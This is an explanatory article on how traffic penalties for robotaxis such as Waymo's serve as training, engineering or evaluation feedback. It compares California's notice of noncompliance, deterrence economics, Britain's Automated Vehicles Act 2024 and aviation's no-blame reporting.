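# Traffic penalties as feedback for automated driving

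## How a driverless car is penalised and what counts as feedback

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that do all the driving, within set conditions, without a human driver. Companies such as Waymo use these systems to run robotaxis, which carry paying passengers. If a robotaxi breaks a traffic rule, the company may face a parking fine, a police notice, a recall or limits on its operating permit. Traffic penalties developed around human drivers, who can change how they drive after a fine. A fine does not change software until a person or a learning algorithm acts on it, so the penalty has to include usable information about what the car did.

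In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers early on a Saturday morning when a Waymo made an illegal U-turn at a light in front of them, according to *Driverless Car Makes Illegal U-Turn in Front of Calif. Police Officers*. The car pulled over and connected them to a Waymo employee over its built-in communication system, KTNV reported. The officers told the company about the "glitch" but wrote no ticket because there was no driver to give it to. The department posted that its citation books "don't have a box for 'robot'" (Newsday, 2025). The police hoped that Waymo would reprogram its cars. Waymo said it was looking into the situation, according to *Cops see illegal U-turn 'right in front of them'* (Sweeney, 2025).

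The stop was good feedback in one respect, because Waymo heard about the violation on the spot from eyewitnesses. But it produced no citation that a regulator could count, and it did not require Waymo to tell anyone what had gone wrong or whether the company had fixed it.

### Tickets for cars and tickets for drivers

Police could have ticketed the same car for parking illegally, because a parking ticket attaches to the vehicle and the registered owner pays regardless of who left it there. A moving violation, such as speeding or making an illegal turn, attaches to a person. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesperson for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses drivers and grants permits to driverless fleets, explained the old rule in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*. He said police had to issue the citation to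 a licensed person because it addressed that person's driving and went on their licence. Parking tickets were therefore one of the few ways to fine a robotaxi in California, as The Washington Times (2025) pointed out a few months before the San Bruno stop.

In New York City, camera citations work like parking tickets. The camera records a plate and the city bills the registered owner, without establishing who was driving. Streetsblog NYC (2026) tracked the plates of Waymo's cars there. Waymo's testing permits expired on 1 April 2026, and humans took over the driving. By 21 July, one car had received nine speeding tickets in about five weeks. Another had received three tickets for speeding, one for a red light and two for driving in a bus lane since early April. Streetsblog judged that the cars had not driven recklessly while the software was in charge. Counting tickets by plate alone would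 have wrongly attributed the human drivers' violations to the software.

| Violation | Who receives the penalty | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal parking, San Francisco | Waymo, which pays through a city programme for fleets | A fine |
| Speeding or running a red light on camera, New York City | The registered owner of the plate | A fine, whoever or whatever was driving |
| Moving violation that police see, California, before 1 July 2026 | The human driver, or nobody if the car had none | A citation against the driver's licence, or nothing |
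| Moving violation by an engaged automated system, California, since 1 July 2026 | The manufacturer | A notice with no fine, and possible action against the permit |

The table covers two American jurisdictions. Elsewhere, local traffic and vehicle law determines who is responsible for a driverless car, and it may not hold the manufacturer responsible as California does.

### California's notice of noncompliance

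California filled the gap in two steps. A 2024 statute, Assembly Bill 1777, created the "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and in April 2026 the DMV adopted the regulations that put it into practice. Police have had the power to issue notices since 1 July 2026. (A briefing for legislators, the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), gives the date as 1 January. The text of the regulation has July.)

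Section 228.42 of the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the procedure. Any peace officer who observes an alleged violation of the state Vehicle Code, or of a local traffic ordinance adopted under it, may issue a notice. The officer must confirm on the form that the autonomous technology was engaged, name the alleged violation, and give the date, time, location and licence plate. The notice goes to the manufacturer of the autonomous technology, which in San Bruno would have been Waymo.

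How the notice reaches the manufacturer and the DMV depends on whether the officer stopped the car. In a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice where the vehicle keeps its registration and insurance papers, and may also give a copy to a company representative who comes to the scene. The manufacturer then has 72 hours from receipt to submit the notice to the DMV electronically. If there was no stop, for example because the officer saw the car run a light but could not follow it, the officer has 72 hours from the incident to send copies to both the manufacturer and the DMV. The manufacturer's 72 hours start when its copy arrives, so its report can reach the DMV six days or more after the incident.

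Under section 228.42, police send the DMV a copy of the notice directly if they do not stop the car, but if they do stop it, the only route the section provides to the DMV is through the company accused of the violation. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) warns companies that submitting a notice late can lead the DMV to restrict, suspend or revoke their permits. It is less clear when the deadline starts to run. Section 38752 of the California Vehicle Code counts 72 hours from when the notice is issued but lets the DMV choose another timeframe, and the DMV chose to count from receipt. Section 228.42 does not define when a company has received a paper notice that is still in one of its cars. This situation is plausible, since *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that a Waymo drove through San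 Francisco in November 2026 with a parking ticket stuck to its windshield.

An officer can also mark a notice for priority review if the driving reasonably led the officer to believe that the car presented "a clear or potential danger or risk of injury to others". This cuts the manufacturer's deadline from 72 hours to 24 but sets no deadline for the DMV's own review.

What happens next is largely up to the DMV. Groveman told the Los Angeles Times that it reviews the incident, investigates where necessary and decides what remediation, if any, the company owes. Under the California DMV regulation it can go on to:

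- demand technical data about the incident, including speed, braking and steering commands, camera footage, and audio and video of the stop
- send a "Preliminary Information Notice", which can require the company to identify every incident of the same type, explain the causes, give the software version and describe what it has done to prevent a repeat
- restrict the permit, by cutting the number of cars, the area, the road types, the weather conditions or the hours, or by putting a human back on board
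- suspend or revoke the permit, normally after 30 days' written notice

The DMV can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard". It did so in November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). A company under such an order has five days to request a hearing, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request, but the order stays in force in the meantime.

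The restrictions in the middle of that list are new. Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly briefing. When cars from Cruise, a rival of Waymo's, blocked emergency responders and collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV did not want to shut the company down, so it negotiated a voluntary halving of the fleet. Those rules also left the DMV little it could do about a single illegal U-turn. Graded restrictions at least let it respond to a run of small violations without suspending the permit.

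### Why a notice is not a ticket

A company pays nothing on receiving a notice, because neither the statute nor the regulation attaches a fine to it, and there is no driver's licence on which to record the violation. Under the California Vehicle Code, a notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer may dispute what happened or whether anything happened at all. News reports usually call the notice a ticket, as in the headline of CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. The Los Angeles Times used "ticketed", and Jacobs, in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*, wrote that "the company pays the price".

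Before the statute took effect, critics also complained that it did not specify what would happen if a company received a notice or failed to pass one on, according to Land Line, a truckers' magazine. The DMV has since put a company's permit at risk if it fails to pass on a notice. Receiving a notice still has no fixed consequence, and the regulator decides what follows.

Calling the notice a "ticket" both overstates and understates it. A ticket brings a small, predictable fine every time, while a notice costs the company nothing unless the regulator decides to act on it, which can mean taking a thousand cars off the road. This gives the company a very different incentive when it decides how much engineering effort to put into preventing illegal U-turns.

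News coverage up to mid-November 2026 gives no count of the notices police have issued under the new power since July. Maxwell, for instance, describes the procedure in some detail and gives an exact count of Waymo's parking tickets, but has no figure for notices. Without one, nobody outside the DMV and the companies can tell whether police use notices routinely or rarely, or how often a notice has any consequence.

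### What gets lost between the street and the software

If the San Bruno car made the same turn in front of the same officers today, they would have an official way to report the violation to the people who could prevent the next one. Much of the information about it would be lost along the way.

An observer on the pavement cannot tell whether a car made an illegal U-turn because it failed to see the sign, relied on a map that lacked the restriction, or registered the sign and planned the turn anyway. These faults need different fixes, and only the car's own data can distinguish them. The California DMV regulation requires a recorder that captures at least 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision, and companies must keep that data for three years. That rule does not apply to this turn because the car hit nothing, so the company may keep the data only as long as its own practice allows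 or until the DMV asks for it.

Someone also has to see the violation. The San Bruno officers were there to look for drunk drivers, and on another night the turn would have left no official record. Robotaxis that stop in traffic provide some evidence of how much goes unseen. The California State Assembly briefing draws on a January 2023 letter in which San Francisco's transportation authority described such stops from emergency calls. The reported cases were probably a fraction of the total, because most came late at night, when few people are around to notice, and many people would not think to call 911 about a stalled car. The DMV had learned of these stops only from social media and the news. Moving violations may be even easier to miss, since the car drives on.

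The notice has no required field for the car's speed, the weather, the other traffic, the software version, or whether a person had just advised the car remotely (companies call this remote assistance). The forms for two cars running different software versions could therefore be identical, even if one version had already fixed the problem. The DMV can ask for the version number afterwards.

A human driver who contests a ticket gets a ruling from a court. The regulation provides hearings for companies whose permits the DMV refuses, restricts, suspends or revokes, but section 228.42 provides none for a company, such as Waymo, that disputes a notice. A set of notices could therefore include accurate observations, honest mistakes and unresolved disputes, and the forms would not show which were which.

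Sanctions are imprecise feedback. A restriction on a fleet is typically a response to a pattern of incidents, and an engineer cannot tell from a smaller service area which incident mattered most. The rules partly make up for this by requiring the company to submit data on how it has addressed the deficiencies before a restriction is lifted, so the DMV eventually learns something about the repair.

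Next, the information has to reach the right people inside the company. A Waymo spokesperson told the local outlet Gazetteer SF that the company pays its San Francisco parking tickets through a city fleet programme and is working on its parking. But a company can pay every fine on time without any engineer looking at where the cars had stopped.

The last step is to change the software. A driverless fleet has an advantage over human drivers here, because an update can correct every car that receives it, while a ticket corrects at most one motorist. But outsiders can seldom connect a particular violation to a particular update. The DMV can require a company to describe its remedy, but the sections on information requests do not require anyone to publish the answer. Recalls are easier to trace, because the manufacturer has to file a defect report with the federal road safety regulator, the National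 Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and give the DMV a copy the same day.

### Training, engineering and evaluation

"Feedback" from a penalty can mean a training signal, an engineering signal or an evaluation signal. Much of the disagreement about penalties comes from confusing these meanings.

A training signal is a number that a learning algorithm uses to adjust the driving software. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score called the reward, and shifts towards whatever scores well. Suppose a program learning to drive this way in a simulator earns one point for each second it saves and loses 50 points for an illegal U-turn. A U-turn that saves 40 seconds then nets −10, and training pushes the software away from it. If the penalty is 30, the same turn nets +10, and training pushes the software towards breaking the law. The penalty has to be large enough,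 and the simulator has to apply it to illegal turns consistently and connect it with the action that caused it. A notice of noncompliance is a poor training signal because it contains no number, arrives days late, and covers one turn that an officer happened to see.

An engineering signal is a report that leads people to investigate and change the software or the operation. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Texas officials had documented at least 19 cases in a single school year of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, some while students were getting on or off, and that Waymo had announced a voluntary recall of its software. People read the reports and decided that the software needed changing, so no algorithm had to process a fine. They could also turn such a report into a training signal by rebuilding the scene in simulation and penalising the wrong move, but they would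 have to investigate first.

An evaluation signal is a measure that a regulator, a company or the public uses to judge how well a system drives. Streetsblog tried to use its tally of camera tickets as one, which worked only because the reporters knew when humans had been driving. The DMV would also be using notices as an evaluation signal if it restricted a permit for what Groveman called "repeated noncompliance".

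Engineers can learn a lot from a single well-documented school bus incident even if nobody knows how many others occurred. The same incident is almost useless for evaluation unless it is also known how many miles the fleet drove, or how many buses it met, and how many violations went unrecorded. The California DMV regulation provides part of this information by requiring companies to report each quarter how many miles each of their commercial robotaxis drove in autonomous mode. A public count of notices would make it possible to calculate notices per mile, though the rate would still depend on where police were looking.

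### The penalty schedule and the enforcement record

The difference between a penalty schedule and an enforcement record also matters for learning from penalties. The schedule is the published list of fines and licence points for each offence, and it exists whether or not anyone gets caught. The record is the data on violations that someone detected and acted on.

Waymo's parking tickets in San Francisco increased about sevenfold from 2024 to 2025, but the average fine has barely changed. The company received 589 tickets in 2024, with fines of $65,065, or about $110 each. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026), citing city data, reports 4,178 tickets in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026. Fines from January 2025 to mid-July 2026 came to $957,008, or about $115 a ticket. Waymo was also running many more cars by then, so the count alone does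 not show whether the average car parked better or worse.

A developer could copy a penalty schedule into a simulator and deduct points for every offence without any tickets being issued. The schedule would show how heavily the legislature penalises each offence, but not how the cars behave on real streets. That information is in the record, though the record is incomplete. Maxwell reports that 2,038 of the San Francisco tickets were for occupying spaces meant for particular vehicles, such as tour buses, and that 577 came from one stretch near Pier 39, at 85 North Point Street. Waymo could use the record to identify that kerb as a place to investigate, which it could not do from the schedule alone.

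## The case for fines that make companies pay for dangerous driving

A company that knows where its cars stop illegally still needs a reason to do something about it. The economics of deterrence offers a financial reason, which is to make each violation cost the company more than it gains. On this view, San Francisco's parking fines and California's notices, which carry no fine, both leave violations too cheap, and lawmakers could fix that by raising the amount companies are charged.

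The approach comes from Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago. In *Crime and punishment*, Becker (1968) analysed law enforcement as a set of public choices about how much to spend on police and courts, which affects an offender's chance of conviction, and how large a punishment to impose and in what form. Crime and the effort to fight it both impose losses on society, so there is an optimal amount of crime, at which the total loss is lowest, as Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*. For traffic, that means preventing violations that do more harm than good, where this takes a reasonable amount of police time, and tolerating the rest.

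### How large the fine has to be

Suppose that an actor gains g dollars by breaking a rule, that enforcement catches a share p of violations (the detection probability), and that the fine is F. Each violation then costs the actor pF in fines on average. An actor who cares only about money, and who regards a 1% chance of losing $100 as equivalent to losing $1 for certain, breaks the rule whenever

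g > pF

The violation also does h dollars of harm to other people. If we count the actor's gain as part of society's, the violation is worthwhile when g is greater than h and wasteful when it is smaller. The actor will make the choice that is best for society if the expected fine equals the harm, so that pF = h, or

F = h/p

Dividing by p makes up for the violations that nobody catches. In *Remedies for Robots*, a law review article on what courts can do when a robot causes harm, Lemley and Casey (2019) trace this rule to Becker and to later work by the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell. One advantage of the rule is that the authority doesn't need to know g. It estimates h and p, and the company decides whether a particular violation is worth the money.

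Suppose a robotaxi can save $2 by stopping illegally to pick up a passenger. Parking officers ticket one such stop in 200, and a ticket costs $115, roughly the San Francisco average. (The other numbers are illustrative.) The expected fine is $115/200, or about $0.58, so the company gains about $1.42 per stop on average. If each stop does $5 of harm, for example by holding up a bus, the fine would have to be $5 × 200 = $1,000 for the expected fine to equal the harm. The company would then lose an average of $3 on a stop that saves $2. It would still gain from a stop that saves $8, and under the theory it should make that stop because the saving exceeds the harm.

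A $500 fine would also deter the $2 stop, since the expected cost of the fine would be $2.50. But the company would still profit from a stop that saves it $4 and does $5 of harm. The city could instead keep the $115 fine and ticket one stop in 23, but that would take far more parking officers. Raising the fine costs the city almost nothing, so the cheapest policy in theory is a large fine and few tickets.

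Most of the harm from dangerous driving is the risk of a crash. If running a particular red light has a one in 50,000 chance of causing a crash that costs $500,000, the expected harm is $10. If only one violation in 200 is detected, the right fine is 200 times that, or $2,000. At an empty junction where the chance of a crash is one in a million, the expected harm is $0.50 and the right fine is $100. (These numbers are illustrative too.) A penalty schedule that charges the same amount for both will be too lenient at the first junction or too harsh at the second.

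The hardest number to pin down is p. As Lemley and Casey point out, the multiplier requires a good estimate of how many violations go undetected, which is tough to get for a new technology. It can also vary a great deal from street to street:

| Share of illegal stops ticketed | Expected cost of a $115 fine | Expected cost of a $1,000 fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | $5.75 | $50 |
| 1 in 200 | $0.58 | $5 |
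| 1 in 2,000 | $0.06 | $0.50 |

If a city set its fine at $1,000 because 1 in 200 illegal stops is caught on average, a company would pay, on average, ten times the harm it causes on a heavily patrolled street and a tenth of the harm on a quiet one. The company could then cut its bill by moving its illegal stops to quiet streets, with no benefit to anyone else. Lemley and Casey cite Polinsky and Shavell's warning that high sanctions may lead offenders to try harder to avoid detection.

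### Why a fleet may suit the theory better than a driver

A motorist who makes ten illegal stops a year, with a one in 200 chance of a ticket each time, will get a ticket about once every 20 years. Hardly anyone plans around a fine that rare. At the same rate, a company whose fleet makes a million illegal stops a year will get about 5,000 tickets, somewhat more than Waymo received in San Francisco in 2025, and can budget for them. It can record every stop, calculate what the stops save and what they cost, and change the policy for all its cars at once.

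Human drivers often make no such calculation. Lemley and Casey describe an Ohio case, *French v. Dwiggins*, about a fatal motorcycle accident that happened around the time the state expanded the damages available for wrongful death. The court said the defendant could not reasonably have been expected to behave differently because of the change. A company, by contrast, has months to decide how its cars should behave at a junction and can consult lawyers.

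Large, rare penalties also raise less of a fairness problem for a fleet than for individual people. A guaranteed year in prison and a 10% chance of ten years have the same expected length, but the second policy ruins a few unlucky people and lets everyone else go. Lemley and Casey suggest that this approach "may be tailor-made for robots", because nobody needs to worry about treating robots equitably. The company that pays is still a legal person with rights, but over thousands of violations its total fines will be roughly the expected amount.

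The strongest claim that companies will respond in this way comes from Casey (2017), in *Amoral Machines*. Casey was arguing against philosophers and engineers who wanted to give driverless cars a moral code. He used the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's idea of a "bad man" who cares nothing for ethics but wants to avoid paying damages or going to jail. Casey argues that a profit-maximising company will build cars that behave like the bad man, minimising the company's legal liability rather than harm.

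Casey illustrates the difference with five teenagers who run into the road after a ball. The car must either hit them or swerve and overturn, injuring its one passenger. If the company must pay for all injuries regardless of fault, swerving is more profitable because injuring one person costs less than injuring five. If the law instead excuses the company whenever the victims' own negligence contributed to the accident, the company owes the teenagers nothing but must still pay for the passenger. Hitting the teenagers is then more profitable, even though the two cases are morally identical. Casey concludes that people who dislike how the cars behave should change the legal incentives, because lecturing the engineers will not help.

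His other example is Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, which kept closely to the posted speed limit. Any other choice of speed would have changed the risk to a vast number of people, yet Tesla's engineers looked to the law rather than to moral philosophy. The example shows that legal rules shape design, but it is weaker evidence for Becker's condition. The expected fine for driving slightly over the limit is tiny, so a company that compared only g with pF might well have chosen to speed. Tesla may have kept to the limit because it feared lawsuits after a crash, or its engineers may have treated the limit as binding whatever the fine.

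Lemley and Casey are more cautious than Casey was when writing alone. They imagine a machine, *rabota economicus*, that would delight an economist by weighing every cost correctly, and then give reasons why it may not appear. Somebody has to convert a fine into terms that affect the driving software, and the people who could do that may never learn of the fine. Programmers may resent interference from the legal department or see no reason to take the law into account, and divisions of a company may have conflicting targets.

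The fine may also go to the wrong company. If one company owns the cars and another develops the software, a parking fine puts pressure on the developer only if a contract lets the owner pass it on. Even when one company does both, fines are only one of its costs. Lemley and Casey note that lost sales and bad publicity can outweigh legal liability, and that a company may accept some injuries to reach a market first. In that case, g would be much larger than the $2 of time saved on a single trip.

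### Making manufacturers pay the state for crashes

A deterrence advocate can avoid the problem of detection by charging for crashes, since serious crashes seldom go unnoticed. Shavell (2020), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, points out that people in driverless cars will be passengers, so penalising careless drivers will do little to make the roads safer. Many commentators instead recommend strict manufacturer liability, under which the manufacturer pays for the harm whether or not it was at fault. In Shavell's model, this would tend to leave accident risks the same as with no liability at all.

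A simplified collision shows how that can happen. Two driverless cars from different manufacturers collide, and each car's occupants suffer $10,000 of harm. With no liability, each side, counting the manufacturer and its customers together, bears its own $10,000. With strict liability to the victims, each manufacturer pays $10,000 to the people in the other car, so each side pays and receives the same amount and is still $10,000 worse off. The crash did $20,000 of harm in total, but avoiding it would have been worth only $10,000 to either side.

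Shavell proposes a new form of strict liability under which damages go to the state. In the simplified collision, each side would suffer $10,000 of harm and pay another $10,000 to the state, so it would face the full $20,000. Shavell argues that this rule would reduce risks better than conventional liability and would be easy to administer. Injured passengers would need another source of compensation, such as their own insurance.

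A payment to the state for causing harm is much like a traffic fine, except that a crash triggers it. The authority does not need a multiplier if it learns of every crash, and it can measure the harm afterwards instead of predicting it. But if a manufacturer already pays in full for crashes at red lights, a red-light fine that also covers the risk of a crash charges it twice. The fine should cover only what the crash payments miss, such as delays to other traffic.

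Economists disagree about the best rule. *Liability for Robots* proposes making manufacturers liable for accidents that happen even when nobody was negligent. It argues that this would give manufacturers the right incentive to invest in safety research, lower the price of safer robots and drive unsafe ones out of the market. These results come from theoretical models that assume how companies respond to costs, and they do not test whether robotaxi companies respond that way.

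### When a fine turns a duty into a purchase

The best-known evidence against the simple theory comes from *A Fine Is a Price*, a 2000 paper by the economists Gneezy and Rustichini about parents who collected their children late from private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. When parents were late, a teacher had to stay after closing time. Six centres introduced a fine and four served as a control group, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary of the study. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late parents. The six centres then charged 10 shekels per child whenever a parent was more than ten minutes late, and dropped the fine after twelve weeks.

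After day-care centres introduced a fine for parents who came late, the number of late parents rose significantly, and it did not fall when the fine ended. If the fine had simply added a cost, fewer parents should have come late. Gneezy and Rustichini argue that parents and the centres had an incomplete contract, because it did not specify what would happen to a parent who came late. The fine may have changed what parents believed would happen. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, a replication study by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, describes the explanation as one in which the fine turned the teacher's extra care into a commodity. On this account, parents who had felt obliged to be on time could now buy more time.

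One reply is that a fine of h/p is meant to be a price. If an extra half hour costs a teacher 40 shekels' worth of time and annoyance, and the centre charges 40 shekels, then parents who pay and come late have done nothing wrong by the theory's standards. On this reading, the Haifa centres set the price too low. The experiment tested only one small fine, so it doesn't show what a large one would have done. When a French city later fined late parents at its municipal day-care centres, the Haifa result did not recur. That city's fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income. The city also explained to parents how lateness affected the staff, and it could eventually exclude the child. We therefore can't separate the effect of the money from that of the explanation or the threat of exclusion.

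The reply works only if the authority can set the fine at the level of the harm. If it cannot, a small fine could be worse than none, because it weakens the sense of obligation without replacing it with an adequate price. Although a company doesn't feel guilt, its employees do, and a fine could remove it. An engineering team that had treated "never stop in a bus lane" as a requirement might reconsider once the finance department showed that each stop cost 58 cents. The Haifa result also suggests that the requirement might not come back if the city later abolished the fine. This is a guess by analogy, since Gneezy and Rustichini studied parents, not companies.

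### Which violations should be for sale

Hardly anyone would object if a robotaxi company paid $1,000 to let a sick passenger out in a loading bay. More people would object if it paid to pass a stopped school bus while children were getting off, even if the company could show that this saved time and hurt nobody. *Prices and Sanctions*, by the legal economist Cooter (1984), gave this distinction its standard terms. A price is what someone pays to do a permitted thing, and a sanction is a punishment for doing a forbidden one. Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?*, a summary of Cooter's argument, illustrates prices with parking and sanctions with drunk driving.

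With a price, the cost rises in step with the harm, so an actor who goes slightly further pays slightly more. With a sanction, the cost jumps as soon as the actor enters the forbidden zone. This makes a sanction less sensitive to errors in setting its size. If the authority intends an expected penalty of $50 but has overestimated p by a factor of five, the actual expected penalty is $10, which still outweighs a $2 gain from the violation. The same error in a price would have the company paying a fifth of the harm. Living Economics suggests that, because most people obey a reasonable rule with a reasonable sanction, choosing the right rule may matter more than setting the penalty exactly. The authority still has to draw the boundary in the right place, since a sanction also deters harmless acts that fall inside the forbidden zone.

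Lemley and Casey illustrate the choice with a red light. A programmer can ban the car from ever entering the junction on red, or can assign a cost to doing so that the car weighs against its other goals. A ban applies whatever the price of a ticket, while a car that weighs costs will sometimes run the light. But a strict ban would stop a car from entering the junction to escape an oncoming truck, and programmers can write exceptions only for situations they have thought of. Lemley and Casey therefore expect that most legal penalties will be programmed into robots as costs, and that outright bans will seldom make sense.

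The law does not have to put a price on every violation. A city could charge for illegal stops according to the harm they do, while a regulator could restrict a company's permit for passing a school bus. Lemley and Casey themselves distinguish between remedies that make a company absorb a cost and remedies that try to stop the conduct, though some companies will treat both as a cost of doing business. They also suggest judging robots against others of their type, for instance by shutting down the worst 10% in a category every year, which a company could not avoid by paying for each violation.

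California's notices mix the two awkwardly. Suppose that a permit restriction would cost a company $10 million and that each notice raises the chance of one by 1 in 10,000. A notice then has an expected cost of $1,000, the same as the fine in the illegal-stop example. But the company can only guess at that chance, so it can't plan around a notice as it could around a published fine. Some uncertainty may be useful for conduct that society wants to forbid, because it prevents the company from working out exactly how many violations it can afford.

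### Why a personal fine may be too small for a company

In Becker's model, a company's size doesn't affect whether a fine deters it, although critics of robotaxi fines often compare the fine with it. The company multiplies a $115 ticket by the chance of getting it and compares the result with the $2 it gains from an illegal stop. If the expected fine is $5, even a very rich company loses money by stopping illegally.

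A human driver's ticket often involves more than a fine. A moving violation can put points on the driver's licence, raise insurance costs and eventually take the licence away. Legislatures set many fines for drivers who also face those consequences, so a fleet that receives only the fine gets a smaller penalty for the same offence. Lemley and Casey add that a corporation cannot go to jail, so it may view even a penalty that lawmakers designed to stop the conduct as a cost of doing business.

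Once the fine is high enough, a large fleet should respond more strongly than a small one. The fleet discussed earlier makes a million illegal stops a year and saves $2 on each. At $115 a ticket, it pays about $575,000 in fines and saves $2 million, so it has no financial reason to stop even if the engineering is free. At $1,000 a ticket, it pays $5 million, and ending the stops would leave it $3 million a year better off. A $2 million software change would pay for itself in eight months. For a company with 10,000 illegal stops a year, the same change would take more than 60 years to pay off, so it would be cheaper to keep paying the fines.

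Some would go further and scale the fine to a company's revenue, as the French city scaled its day-care fine to family income. If the fine is meant as a price for the offence, this would be a mistake on Becker's terms, because two identical stops outside the same station do the same harm, and charging the larger company more would make it avoid stops that were worth making. The argument for scaling is better when the offence is forbidden, because the fine is then meant to ensure that nobody finds the violation worthwhile, and a company competing for customers in a new city may gain far more from it than the seconds saved on one trip.

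## The case for treating violations as safety reports

The right fine under Becker's rule depends on how many violations go undetected, and authorities rarely know that number. The company is better placed to find out, because it can search its cars' data for illegal turns that no officer saw. Some lawyers and safety researchers therefore care more about getting this information than about collecting fines.

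A regulator can use reports of violations to help everyone learn from mistakes or to gain leverage over companies, and the two uses require different treatment of the company. Learning depends on companies volunteering their mistakes, so the regulator should be lenient with those that do. For leverage, it needs a record of violations that it can use against a company that fails to improve.

### Why the Law Commissions wanted less blame

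The most developed plan for learning from violations comes from Britain. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that advise on law reform, proposed a new system of responsibility for self-driving cars in *Automated Vehicles*, their joint report of January 2022. While the car was driving itself, the person in the driving seat would be a "user-in-charge", who could not be prosecuted for speeding, running a red light or dangerous driving. Responsibility would pass to the manufacturer or software developer that had put the car forward for approval. If the car drove in a way that would be a crime for a human, a regulator would take the matter up with that company.

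The Commissions preferred to replace the driver's criminal penalties with regulatory sanctions for the company, rather than criminal ones, because they wanted a "no-blame safety culture that learns from mistakes". The Law Society of Scotland's *Rules of the driverless road* explains that overly harsh penalties could encourage companies to cover things up. Under the proposals, the regulator could start with an informal warning and move on to formal warnings, civil penalties or compliance orders, according to MLex's *Carmakers, software firms must be liable for self-driving vehicles*.

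The Commissions still recommended a criminal offence for one kind of conduct, misrepresenting or withholding information that matters for safety, because the regulator would rely heavily on what companies told it. A named senior person would be accountable for the accuracy of the information, and the offence would be more serious if it led to a death or serious injury.

If the San Bruno U-turn had happened in Britain under this scheme, nobody would have been prosecuted, and the regulator would have asked the company what caused the turn. But if the company had hidden a fault in its maps, and the same fault had later killed a cyclist, the senior person who vouched for the information could have been prosecuted.

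### What the Automated Vehicles Act allows

Parliament adopted much of this plan two years later. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the transport secretary three kinds of notice to use when a self-driving vehicle commits a traffic infraction. If a car stops in a bus lane and holds up a busload of passengers, for example, the minister could issue:

- a compliance notice, which tells the company to take steps that make similar infractions less likely, and sets a deadline
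- a redress notice, which tells the company to put right or compensate for the loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance that the car caused
- a monetary penalty notice, which makes the company pay the government a sum up to a limit set in regulations

A British compliance notice is much closer to engineering feedback than California's notice of noncompliance, which reports an alleged violation and leaves the DMV to decide what to do. The British notice must give the minister's reasons and state what the company has to do. It can specify only the result, such as no more stops in bus lanes at rush hour, and leave the method to the engineers. One notice can cover several infractions, which suits a software fault that appears in many cars.

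If the company ignores a compliance notice, the minister can fine it and add a sum for each day it fails to act. The regulations may tie the maximum fine to the company's turnover. A schedule to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the minister to announce any of these notices in advance and consider the company's reply before issuing it. The company can also appeal, whereas California's rules provide no hearing on a disputed notice.

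Beyond notices and fines, the Act lets the minister change, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation to drive itself. Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a law firm's summary, describes such measures as a response to severe or repeated violations. The Act also provides for statutory inspectors, who investigate what went wrong in incidents but have no role in deciding who was to blame. It includes the offences the Commissions asked for, making it a crime to give false safety information or withhold it, with liability for senior managers and a more serious offence where someone dies or suffers serious injury.

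However, the Act is stricter than the phrase "no-blame" suggests. The minister can fine a company for a single infraction without first issuing a compliance notice, and the chapter on civil sanctions does not guarantee a smaller fine for a company that reports its own car. Whether companies feel safe reporting violations will depend on how ministers use their discretion.

The system is also unfinished. The sections on civil sanctions did not come into force when the Act passed, and a year later SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2025), a law firm's review, described the new framework as still awaiting commencement. According to Shoosmiths' *Beyond the green light*, the government has since asked what information companies should report about incidents, and how. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS) lists the main regulations and a separate set on monetary penalties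 among the legislation still to come. The fines depend on the penalty regulations because the minister must set the cap in regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole Act working in the second half of 2027. Until then, Britain has a design for learning from violations but no evidence that companies will disclose more under it.

### How aviation gets people to report

The Commissions borrowed the no-blame idea from aviation (PoliticsHome, 2022). The American aviation reporting system has run since 1975, and its rules show what a regulator must give up to get honest reports.

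A pilot might mishear an instruction and climb to the wrong altitude without hurting anyone, and perhaps without anyone else noticing. Under *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, the pilot can send a written report to NASA. NASA has no power to punish pilots. The FAA chose NASA because the agency expected people to report more if somebody other than the enforcer read the raw reports. NASA removes the names, analyses the reports and publishes its findings. It also returns a strip of the form to the pilot as proof of filing.

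The pilot gets two protections. The FAA may not use the report as evidence in an enforcement action, and it does not ask NASA who wrote it. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, say from radar, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if:

- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
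- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
- the pilot proves that he or she filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot learned or should have learned of it

The bargain therefore covers people who seldom make honest mistakes, when those mistakes have no serious consequences. Confidentiality is also limited, because NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with names attached.

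A robotaxi fleet would have trouble qualifying on these terms. The five-year condition makes sense for one pilot, but a fleet of a thousand cars shares one company's record. After an official finding against any one car, the company would lose the waiver for all the others for five years.

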